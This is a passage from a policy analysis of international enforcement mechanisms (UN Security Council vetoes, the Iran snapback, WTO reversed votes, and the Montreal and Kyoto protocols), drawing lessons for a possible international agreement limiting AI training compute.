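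At the UN Security Council's *9048th meeting* (2022), China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, argued that members should choose the kind of action through consultations and that one country shouldn't dictate it. He had wanted a presidential statement, which imposes no sanctions. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador ISHIKANE Kimihiro* (2022), Japan's ambassador pointed out that every permanent member had agreed to the oil clause. Japan had the better reading, because a presidential statement would not have restricted petroleum. But the clause didn't specify an amount, so a cut of one barrel would have satisfied it.

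The American ambassador also said that North Korea had suspended intercontinental missile tests for five years after the promise. The pause lasted closer to four years and coincided with the summits of 2018 and 2019, so it is hard to say how much the clause contributed.

If a clause had lowered the cap to 3 million barrels on the day of a launch, the Council would have had no penalty to vote on. Governments could still have disputed whether a launch triggered the clause. In July 2017, Russia blocked a Council statement on a launch and insisted that the missile was only medium-range, while the United States called it intercontinental. To avoid such a dispute, drafters would have had to name someone to classify the missile or define the trigger by something measurable, such as the missile's range.

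Russia used its veto again on 28 March 2024, this time against renewing the panel of experts that reported on violations of the North Korea sanctions. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel, which had been examining Russia's own arms trade with North Korea, closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date, and the United States could veto any attempt to lift them. Eleven governments later set up their own monitoring team without the Council's authority.

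| Resolution | Trigger | Promised response | Left to decide later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1441 (Iraq, 2002) | False declaration and failure to cooperate | "Serious consequences" | The response, and arguably whether it needed a vote | No second resolution, but an invasion |
| 2118 (Syria, 2013) | Non-compliance or chemical attack | Measures under Chapter VII | Proof, targets and penalties | Vetoed in 2017 |
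| 2397 (North Korea, 2017) | Nuclear test or intercontinental launch | Tighter fuel limits | Size of the cut | Vetoed in 2022 |

None of the three accused states had a veto of its own. A compute agreement that promised "further restrictions on chip exports" after a banned training run would have the same weakness as the North Korea clause, and would be weaker still if the accused state could vote. A clause saying "chip deliveries stop for 60 days" would at least prevent arguments about the size of the penalty.

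### Reversing the vote

A veto preserves the outcome that applies when members cannot agree. North Korea's sanctions survived because they continued by default, but the expert panel closed because it needed a vote to continue. Under a reversed vote, the consequence takes effect unless members vote to stop it, so those who want to protect the accused need to win a majority. The Security Council used this rule for the Iran sanctions in Resolution 2231 (2015).

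The World Trade Organization (WTO) has by far the most experience with reversed votes. Under the trade rules that preceded it, a panel of experts could rule that a government had broken its commitments, but the ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. Most losing governments did accept, but in 1993 and 1994 the European side blocked two rulings against its restrictions on banana imports.

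Since 1995, WTO members have had to adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it. The winner would have to join in rejecting its own victory, so adoption is practically certain. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can ask permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Members decide on that request by the same reversed vote, though arbitrators can limit the amount of retaliation. In 1997, members adopted a new ruling against the European banana rules. In 1999, more than three years after the complaint, the United States received permission to retaliate against $191 million of trade a year. A reversed vote removes the political obstacle at the end of a procedure but doesn't speed up the earlier steps.

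Governments have brought more than 600 complaints to the WTO. Members have adopted rulings in more than 200 disputes and have never agreed to reject a ruling. Even so, one government disabled much of the procedure by blocking appointments.

A losing government may appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven judges and needs three to hear a case. Members appoint the judges by consensus, so each member still has a veto over appointments. From 2017, the United States refused to let any vacancy be filled, arguing that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. By December 2019, only one judge remained. Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now suspend the case indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports. By early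 2025, the United States had rejected a proposal to restart appointments more than 80 times. The EU, China and some other members agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but this doesn't bind governments that haven't joined.

If the parties to a WTO dispute can't agree on panel members, either can ask the director-general to choose them. A similar rule for the Appellate Body would have prevented its breakdown. A compute agreement would need such a rule for its chief inspector and any judges, and its budget would have to continue by default. Otherwise, a party that couldn't veto a penalty could still avoid it by blocking the appointments or funding needed to establish a violation.

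Reversed votes can also protect inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused has no right to refuse, as Wasil and colleagues note. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The 12-hour limit would suit a compute agreement, where a violator may need only days to act.

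No government has requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. Governments may fear a retaliatory request, or embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The voting rule protects a request, but a government must first be willing to make one. An inspectorate that could start these inspections itself might be less reluctant, although it too depends on its members' goodwill.

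The European Union adopted the method for penalties on budget deficits. In November 2003, finance ministers declined to act against France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro, for exceeding the deficit limit. Under a 2011 reform, a fine recommended by the European Commission, the EU's executive, takes effect unless a qualified majority of euro-area ministers rejects it within ten days. The accused government has no vote, and a qualified majority means at least 55 per cent of the governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population.

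No country has paid a fine for its deficit under this rule. Spain and Portugal came close in 2016, when a fine of 0.2 per cent of output would have cost Spain about €2 billion. The Commission recommended cancelling both fines, and ministers let the cancellation stand. That year the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, explained leniency towards France's deficit by saying "because it is France". The reform made it hard for ministers to shield one another, so the political judgement moved to the Commission. The EU did fine Spain €19 million in 2015 for misreporting a region's spending. Ministers approved that fine by an ordinary vote, perhaps because a false figure is much easier to prove than an inadequate effort to cut a deficit.

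### What the arithmetic leaves out

Suppose that each of five governments has an independent 20 per cent chance of shielding the accused. If any one of them can veto a penalty, it takes effect only when none does, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If all five must vote to stop the penalty, the probability that they block it is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent, so it takes effect 99.97 per cent of the time.

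The calculation assumes that the governments decide independently, but allies usually don't. If the five act as two blocs, each with a 20 per cent chance of shielding the accused, a penalty passes 64 per cent of the time under the ordinary rule and stands 96 per cent of the time under the reversed one. If all five always vote together, the figure is 80 per cent under either rule. A reversed vote helps most when a few governments vote differently from the rest, as Russia and China did over Syria and North Korea.

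The 20 per cent probability also doesn't account for who is accused. A government will almost certainly vote to shield itself, so an ordinary veto will almost always protect an accused veto-holder. Under a reversed vote, all five must agree to stop the penalty. The accused would need the other four to side with it, so the penalty stands with probability 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84 per cent. This is the main reason to consider a reversed vote for states such as the United States and China, though they may be hard to persuade.

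The rule also makes mistaken penalties hard to stop. Suppose a faulty meter made a training run look illegal, and each government has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to stop the penalty. The table compares this case with a justified penalty, for which the chance is still 20 per cent.

| Votes needed to stop the penalty | Justified penalty takes effect | Mistaken penalty takes effect |
|---|---|---|
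| One of five | 33% | 0.2% |
| Three of five | 94% | 16% |
| All five | 99.97% | 83% |

Requiring three votes looks much better than either extreme. It stops most mistaken penalties and makes penalties for real violators only slightly less certain. The exact figures depend on the assumed probabilities, but the WTO's rule probably goes too far for a severe penalty. Under that rule, an accuser that is one of the five can keep a mistaken penalty in place by refusing to admit the mistake, which raises the last figure in the table from 83 to 100 per cent. The WTO can tolerate this because experts have examined the case before members vote and the worst outcome is a higher tariff.

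### When there are only two parties

An agreement between the United States and China alone would have only two votes. One draft treaty by researchers already proposes a US-China council. If such a council needs both votes to punish a violation, the accused country will block its own punishment. If punishment goes ahead unless both countries vote to stop it, the accuser decides alone. No voting rule lies between these two, because a majority of two members requires both votes.

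The United States and Russia faced this problem in their nuclear treaties. The commissions that handled disputes under the START agreements, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, decided by consensus. Earlier disputes were often technical, and the two sides settled them through the commission or other diplomatic channels. As Wasil and colleagues recount, this stopped working under New START, the last of the treaties. Russia had not met with the United States in the commission since October 2021, and by staying away it could avoid a finding without having to vote against one. It halted inspections in August 2022. The United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine.

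Excluding the accused from the vote works reasonably well in a large body. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the EU's deficit rules both do this, and many governments can still vote. It would not have prevented the 2017 vetoes of sanctions on Syria, because Syria had no vote on the Security Council and two other countries cast the vetoes. In an agreement between two parties, excluding the accused leaves only the accuser to vote. Adding members would help, but they would need some independence from both powers, and many governments sell to one and buy their chips from the other.

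A neutral panel would at least separate the judge from the accuser. If three independent experts each reach the right answer 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But if Washington and Beijing each appoint one member who always supports the government that appointed them, those two votes cancel out. The third member then decides the case and is right only 80 per cent of the time. The main thing the parties would have to negotiate is who that member should be, and an outside official would need the power to appoint someone if they couldn't agree.

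Such a power can keep a case going, but it can't make the loser obey. When the Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part, so the president of an international court in Hamburg appointed four of the five arbitrators under the UN's law of the sea convention. They ruled mostly for the Philippines in 2016. China declared the ruling void and complained that the court's president had been Japanese. The United States also walked out of a case, which Nicaragua had brought at the International Court of Justice over American support for rebels there. It lost in 1986 and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

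Letting the other party act alone avoids long waits and the risk that an empty seat will block a decision. After Russia stopped New START inspections, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June 2023 without asking any commission. The United States or China could suspend a data exchange or a chip delivery just as quickly, which may matter when a training run takes days. But the accuser would be judging its own complaint, perhaps from intelligence it won't share, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement could invent a violation. The accused would probably respond in kind.

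Two powers this size may do best to combine a limited right to act alone with a neutral review. The accuser could impose a small, reversible penalty at once, and a panel could decide within 30 days whether it was justified. The parties would still have to agree on whether the penalty lapses or continues if the panel never meets. The accused would have a reason to obstruct the panel if the penalty would then lapse, as would the accuser if it would continue. To address this, they could agree that the penalty lapses if the accuser fails to appoint its panel member or hand over the evidence by a fixed date, and continues if the accused fails to do so. The outside official could fill the empty seat.

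## The Iran snapback: sanctions that returned without a new vote

The UN Security Council has tried letting an accuser start a penalty on its own, though the penalty was large and hard to reverse. Under a 2015 arrangement that diplomats call snapback, any one of seven governments could bring back the UN's sanctions on Iran by complaining, unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and under the rules the sanctions returned, even though Russia and China objected and both have vetoes. More than a year later, Russia and China still maintain that the sanctions did not return.

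### The bargain of 2015

Between 2006 and 2010, the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. They demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, a process that produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for a bomb. They also banned sales of major weapons to Iran, barred Iran from working on missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, and froze the assets of people and companies involved.

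In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Its text is annexed to the Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015). Iran promised to install no more than 5,060 enrichment centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent (a bomb needs roughly 90 per cent) and keep less than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the UN, the EU and the United States would lift their nuclear sanctions once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps.

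Western governments worried that if Iran cheated later, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the UN sanctions. Iran wanted the sanctions lifted permanently. The compromise lifted them but allowed them to return during the next ten years, after which the Security Council would stop considering the issue. Some accounts credit Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, with the idea. All 15 Council members voted for the compromise on 20 July 2015. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), Russia's ambassador said at the meeting that the deal had reliable filters for resolving disagreements.

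### From complaint to sanctions

Paragraph 36 of the deal sets out those filters. A government that thought another party was breaking its commitments first went to the Joint Commission, a committee of all the parties, which had 15 days to settle the matter. If that failed, the foreign ministers had another 15 days. Either side could also ask for an opinion from an advisory board made up of one member appointed by each side and one independent member. The board also had 15 days, and could work alongside the ministers or instead of them. Its opinion was not binding, but the Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider it. After these 35 days, a government that was still dissatisfied could stop performing its own commitments, notify the UN Security Council, or do both.

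Resolution 2231 lets any "JCPOA participant State" notify the Council. Paragraph 10 lists the participants as China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU and Iran. The EU isn't a state, so seven governments had this right. It was no use to Iran, because a notification could only bring back sanctions on Iran. If the other participants broke their promises, Iran's remedy was to stop keeping its own.

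Under paragraph 11, a participant triggers the snapback by notifying the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". Nobody has to find non-compliance first, and the resolution doesn't define "significant".

The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council doesn't adopt the draft, paragraph 12 brings the six earlier resolutions back into force at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Under paragraph 13, the complainant can prevent this by reporting before that deadline that the issue has been resolved. The returning sanctions don't apply retroactively to contracts companies signed while trade was legal.

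The draft resolution to continue sanctions relief needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive draft. A veto therefore ends the relief and brings the sanctions back, whereas a veto would usually block sanctions.

| Rule | Draft before the Council | Result of one veto |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Impose sanctions | No sanctions |
| Snapback | Continue the relief | Sanctions return |

Russia cannot use its veto to protect Iran, because blocking the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief would restore the sanctions. It needs nine votes for the draft and has to persuade the United States, Britain and France not to vote against it. Any of those three could guarantee that the sanctions return by filing a complaint and then vetoing the draft. Germany has no permanent seat, so it would need a permanent member to veto the draft or at least seven members to decline to vote for it.

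The procedure was quick by the Council's standards. The dispute steps and the 30-day period add up to 65 days, or 30 if the complainant can skip the dispute steps. A violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach about 22 times the example ban's FLOP threshold in 65 days, or about ten times in 30.

A serious disagreement arose over whether a complainant could skip the deal's dispute procedure and go straight to the Security Council. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, the notification to the Council should describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. Paragraph 11 of the resolution, which binds the Council, has no such condition, and paragraph 10 only encourages the parties to use the procedure. The drafters could have prevented much of the later argument by putting the same condition in both texts.

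### The American attempt of 2020

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Two years later, his administration wanted to stop the UN arms embargo on Iran from expiring in October 2020. On 14 August 2020, only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in voting to extend it. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sent the Council a complaint under Resolution 2231.

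American lawyers argued that paragraph 10 listed the United States as a participant and that nobody had amended it. They said that leaving a political deal couldn't change the wording of a binding resolution, and that because the deal wasn't legally binding, leaving it hadn't been a breach that could make the United States forfeit its rights. The other side replied that Trump had announced in his own memorandum that the United States was "ceasing" its participation. They said a government that had left a deal couldn't keep the right to enforce it. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected, including Britain and France.

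The American reading fits the list in paragraph 10, but it would have allowed a government to abandon its side of a deal for two years and then punish its partner for breaking the same deal. The objectors' reading of "participant" was more natural. Still, the resolution didn't say whether a party that leaves keeps the right to trigger snapback, and no one was assigned to decide.

In practice, the decision fell to the Council's president. Indonesia's ambassador, who held the post that August, said he was not in a position to take further action because the members disagreed. No member submitted a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. The United States could have submitted one and vetoed it, but instead it waited 30 days and declared that the sanctions had returned. Almost every other government continued to treat them as lifted. Secretary-General António Guterres said he couldn't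 act while the legal position was uncertain, and the arms embargo expired on schedule. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

### The European complaint of 2025

Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year after the American withdrawal. In July 2019 inspectors confirmed that it had exceeded both the 300-kilogram limit and the 3.67 per cent limit. Britain, France and Germany started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but didn't take the case to the Council. Iran began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021. By May 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of that material, according to the IAEA, enough for several bombs if enriched further.

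Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA Board found Iran non-compliant. On 21 June, the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Board's finding did not authorise force, and Israel must have planned its attack well before the vote. In early July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

That month, the three European governments warned that they would complain to the Council unless talks made progress by the end of August. They offered to support a six-month extension of the October deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. A last meeting in Geneva on 26 August failed, and the three governments sent their notice two days later.

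| Day | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council |
| 12 | 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on steps to resume inspections |
| 22 | 19 September | Draft to continue relief fails: 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstaining |
| 29 | 26 September | Draft to extend relief by six months fails: 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstaining |
| 30 | 27 September | The period ends, and sanctions return at midnight GMT |

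South Korea, as Council president, submitted the draft for the first vote. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, and South Korea and Guyana abstained. China and Russia submitted the second draft, which would have kept the deal in force for another six months, but the Council rejected it the day before the sanctions were due to return.

 

UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported at the time that the snapback would go ahead that weekend.

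Both drafts failed without a veto, because four votes are too few to pass any resolution. If the same nine governments had proposed new sanctions under the ordinary rule, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia and China would have vetoed the proposal. The reversed vote therefore changed the result, even though no country used a veto to restore the sanctions.

Russia and China rejected the outcome. They argued that the Europeans had not followed the dispute procedure and had no right to complain because they had failed to keep their own commitments. The Europeans answered that they had started the procedure in 2020 and that Iran's violations were clear. On 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire, Russia, China and Iran declared that all the sanctions had ended permanently.

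Whether the sanctions are still in force depends on whether the European complaint was valid. Paragraph 8 of Resolution 2231 ends the resolution, and the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme, ten years after the deal took effect, but paragraph 9 cancels that ending if the earlier sanctions have already returned. If the complaint was valid, the sanctions therefore have no end date. Only a Council vote could settle the question, and one side or the other would veto it. The European case looks stronger, because paragraph 11 requires only a complaint from a participant in the deal, and the three European governments, unlike the United States in 2020, had never left it.

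### Sanctions without a working committee

The returning resolutions formally restored a sanctions committee, known as the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the committee works by consensus, so Russia and China could block any action. In April 2026 they apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the expert panel.

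The dispute over the Iran committee also held up the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees, because the Council normally agrees on all the chairs together. In August, the ten elected members and five incoming ones called this the longest such delay in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

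Two Council votes in 2026 had the same tally but different outcomes, because only the second could be vetoed. On 12 March, Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee's work. They lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and the meeting went ahead because the agenda is a procedural matter. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (Massoud, 2026) reports the same tally on 17 September for an American draft to renew the expert panel, which failed because the two votes against were vetoes. The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), so it ran out before the panel had any members.

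Like the North Korea panel, the Iran panel needed a vote to continue. Resolution 1929 had created it for an initial period of one year. Later resolutions renewed it, but the last of these, Resolution 2224, isn't among the six that paragraph 12 restores. So although the penalties could return without a new vote, a veto could still block the panel that was supposed to monitor them.

Without a functioning committee, governments apply the sanctions according to their own view of the law. The EU and Britain restored their own measures within days, and Japan and Turkey also froze assets. Britain's ambassador told the Council in September 2026 that every UN member had to carry out the resolutions, but her Russian counterpart said Moscow would not allow sanctions on Tehran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*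 (2026). In an editorial carried by VOA, the US government accused Russia of violating the restored resolutions by buying short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and by supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026. The UN has no expert panel in place to investigate such claims.

The snapback's economic effect is hard to isolate. American sanctions had already cut Iran off from much of world trade since 2018, and the UN resolutions don't ban purchases of Iranian oil, most of which goes to China.

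### What Iran did, and what inspectors can see

Iran had warned in the text of the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. After the snapback it recalled its ambassadors from London, Paris and Berlin, and in November 2025 it declared the Cairo arrangement with the IAEA over. It had also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty but apparently hasn't, since the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, still described access as Iran's legal obligation in October 2026.

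The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck targets across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire began on 7 April, but the two sides had not reached a final settlement by June. On 9 September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. The snapback had already been used, so any further UN penalty would need a new vote, in which Russia or China could use a veto.

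Grossi told the Council on 27 October that inspectors were working only at the Bushehr nuclear power station (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). They have been unable to verify about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's November report said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's deputy foreign minister has ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026). On 19 November the United States and the three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

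The snapback is at most partly to blame for this. The inspectors left after the June 2025 strikes, about three months before the sanctions returned, and Iran cites the war as its reason for keeping them out. The snapback probably made their return harder by ending the Cairo arrangement, but that arrangement was less than three weeks old and might have failed anyway.

### Did it work?

Supporters can point out that the mechanism worked as its drafters intended. Two permanent members opposed the sanctions and could not stop their return. Governments that accept the result now have a legal basis for seizing arms shipments and freezing assets, which they would never have obtained through a new vote. Iran also kept to the limits while it received the promised relief, and the threat of losing that relief may have helped, though nobody can measure by how much.

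Critics judge the snapback by its effect on Iran's nuclear programme. The threat of renewed sanctions didn't stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and reimposing them didn't get inspectors back in or the enriched uranium accounted for. The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal makes the case a weaker test of deterrence, because from 2018 Iran was already losing much of the relief that the snapback threatened to take away. But while the mechanism kept a veto from blocking the sanctions, it did little to ensure that states enforced them. Even a well-timed snapback would have relied on Russia and China to apply sanctions they opposed.

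### Lessons for a compute agreement

A sentence stating that a party loses the right to complain when it announces its withdrawal could have prevented the 2020 dispute. A compute agreement should include such a sentence and also cover a party that stays in but stops meeting its obligations. Someone outside the dispute, such as a standing legal panel, could then decide within a few days whether a complaint is admissible, so that the decision doesn't fall to whoever is chairing at the time.

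An expiry date can force governments to make a decision they would rather postpone. The three European governments had grounds to complain from July 2019 but waited more than six years. They had to send their notice by about 17 September 2025 to complete the 30-day period before their right expired on 18 October, and Russia was due to take over the Council presidency on 1 October. The deadline led them to act, but only when their right was about to expire, two months after a war and with inspectors already gone. If a compute agreement lets the right to penalise expire, the parties should expect complaints to cluster in the final months. A right that renews with the agreement would give them less reason to rush.

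The size of the penalty helps explain the long wait. In July 2019 Iran was slightly over its limits, and the only penalty available through the Council was the return of all six resolutions, which would probably have ended the deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that snapback would harm the Europeans by 10 units through lost inspections and influence, and that each Iranian violation would harm them by 3. Iran could safely commit three violations, because their combined harm of 9 would still be less than the harm from snapback. A smaller penalty that harmed the Europeans by 1 unit would be worth imposing after the first violation if it reversed that violation. A compute agreement whose only penalty was a full cut-off of chips would have the same problem with small violations.

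A legally valid trigger also doesn't make an objecting government cooperate. If the European reading was correct, Russia and China had a duty to apply the restored sanctions, but that duty had no visible effect on their policy. Drafters should therefore prefer penalties that the willing parties can carry out themselves. A suspension of chip deliveries can work without the consent of the accused state's allies if the governments that control chip production support it, whereas a ban on renting out computing power fails if one country with many data centres ignores it.

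Finally, a snapback requires existing sanctions that can be restored. The Council had built up its sanctions on Iran over four years before suspending them, so it could restore them without agreeing on any new measures. There are no UN sanctions on AI training. The United States could suspend some of its chip controls on China as part of a compute agreement and restore them after a violation, but China has no matching restriction on American chips. The parties could instead draft restrictions on each side, adopt them on the first day of the agreement and suspend them immediately. Both sides would then face penalties for a violation, though each would have to accept the penalties against itself in advance.

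Iran's consent was never needed in the Council, because it had no veto and wasn't a member when the Council imposed the original sanctions or adopted Resolution 2231. China or the United States could have vetoed the first sanctions against itself, leaving nothing to suspend. But once either had allowed a suspended penalty to take effect, its veto could not stop the penalty from returning, just as Russia's could not in September 2025. A reversed vote, in which sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, could therefore legally bind a veto-holder, but only if that government agreed to it at the start. It would still have many ways to obstruct the committees and inspectors afterwards. Resolution 2231 is also a weak legal precedent, because paragraph 27 states that the deal's provisions should not set a precedent for any other state.

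## Penalties that follow by rule in treaties and sanctions laws

The snapback provided a single, large penalty, and the three European governments waited six years to use it. Four other treaties and one American law contain a wider range of penalties, from a written caution to a ban on bank loans, and each has been used. They differ in how much of the penalty follows by rule once somebody has established a violation.

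| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty | Who lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Missed limit or missing data | Meeting of all parties | Help, cautions, or loss of treaty rights | The same meeting |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | Emissions above the limit for 2008–2012 | Enforcement branch of ten elected members | Excess times 1.3 comes off the next limit | Nobody: the party works off the debt |
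| CITES (wildlife trade) | Unsustainable trade, missing reports or weak laws | Standing Committee of governments | Recommended halt to trade | The same committee |
| Glenn Amendment (US law) | Nuclear test by a state outside the recognised five | US president | Loss of aid, arms, credit and some technology | Congress, by a new law |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Failure to correct a violation by a deadline | Conference of all parties | Loss of votes and offices | The same conference |

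Kyoto's deduction and the Glenn sanctions apply automatically. Members of the Montreal Protocol, CITES and the Chemical Weapons Convention know the possible penalties beforehand but still have to choose one after a violation.

### Help before punishment

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. A government can complain about another government, or report itself if it can't comply despite its best efforts. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), the secretariat forwards a complaint to the accused government within two weeks, and that government normally has three months to reply. A committee of ten governments then looks for the causes and recommends a response. Governments involved in the case can't help draft or adopt the recommendation. The meeting of all the parties makes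 the final decision.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the measures the parties can choose from. It starts with money, training and technology, then moves to cautions and finally to suspending treaty rights, including rights to trade and funding. But the list has no deadlines, and nothing obliges the parties to move from one measure to the next.

*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) follows the committee through its first years. By the end of 1995, the committee had invited 16 governments to explain their persistent failure to report data. Four didn't cooperate, but half of those questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. The managers of the treaty's fund for developing countries threatened to withhold money only once, from Mauritania, and got almost immediate results. Victor concludes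 that the committee improved reporting, but that in developing countries the fund's payments for collecting data mattered more.

Russia was a much harder case. Developed countries had to stop producing and using CFCs for all but a few exempt uses by the start of 1996. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine reported their own difficulties to the committee. Russia's economy had shrunk badly, and it couldn't draw on the treaty's fund because it didn't count as a developing country. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, offered to pay for new equipment if the committee first approved Russia's plan for returning to compliance. The committee would then review Russia's progress regularly. In December 1995 the parties also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over its objections.

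Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late, after foreign donors had paid to close the factories. A fine would instead have left the factories running and the government with less money to replace them. The decline of Russian industry also helped end production, so the procedure was not the only cause.

Paying parties that can't comply might encourage others to claim that they can't either. The approved plan and the reviews reduce this risk, but only if outsiders can tell whether a party is unable or unwilling to comply. In a compute agreement, a small country might struggle to keep a register of its chips, and the other parties could reasonably send it software and trained staff. But a government that assembles 10,000 chips for a secret training run has shown that it has the capacity.

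The Montreal Protocol is tougher on countries that haven't joined. Its parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with them unless they can show that they comply anyway. A country that wants to keep buying the chemicals therefore has a reason to join, and a party that left would lose its suppliers. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Every UN member now belongs to the treaty, though funding and the invention of affordable substitutes also encouraged countries to join.

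Some governments, led by Norway, had wanted a tougher procedure for parties that break the rules. Victor explains that strict limits made governments unsure whether they could comply, and so reluctant to accept strong penalties. Negotiators of a compute agreement may also have to trade off strict limits against strict enforcement. *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* ties the legitimacy of newer environmental procedures to helping parties comply, without far-reaching suspensions of their rights. This may be right for pollution, where most violations develop over years and the parties can often still correct them, but it is less convincing for a training run that produces a dangerous model in days.

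### Kyoto's debt

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gases that industrial countries could emit between 2008 and 2012. A draft from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2000) listed "automaticity" as a possible principle of enforcement. The procedures that the parties adopted five years later (UNFCCC, 2005) set up a compliance committee with one branch to help parties comply and another to enforce the limits. If a country exceeded its limit, the enforcement branch would deduct 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance and would lose the right to sell emission units.

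Suppose a country with a limit of 2,800 million tonnes emits 2,900 million. It is 100 million tonnes over the limit and owes 130 million. If its limit for the next period is 2,700 million tonnes, the deduction reduces this to 2,570 million. The extra 30 million works like interest, at about 5.4 per cent a year over five years, so a government gains less by postponing its cuts. If the country fails to repay in the second period, the debt grows to 169 million tonnes.

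However, each government negotiates its own next limit. If this country persuades the others to give it 2,830 million tonnes, the deduction leaves it with the 2,700 million it would have had without the penalty. It can also refuse to accept a next limit.

Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and said staying would cost C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the period ended and long before anyone would have compared Canada's total with its limit. The enforcement branch therefore never had a case against Canada for excess emissions.

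Canada might have faced little penalty even if it had stayed in. The amendment that set limits for 2013 to 2020 entered into force only on the last day of that period, so until then there was no limit in force from which anyone could deduct a debt. Japan and Russia had already refused new limits. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the deduction was binding, because Kyoto required a treaty amendment for binding consequences and the parties had adopted this one by an ordinary decision.

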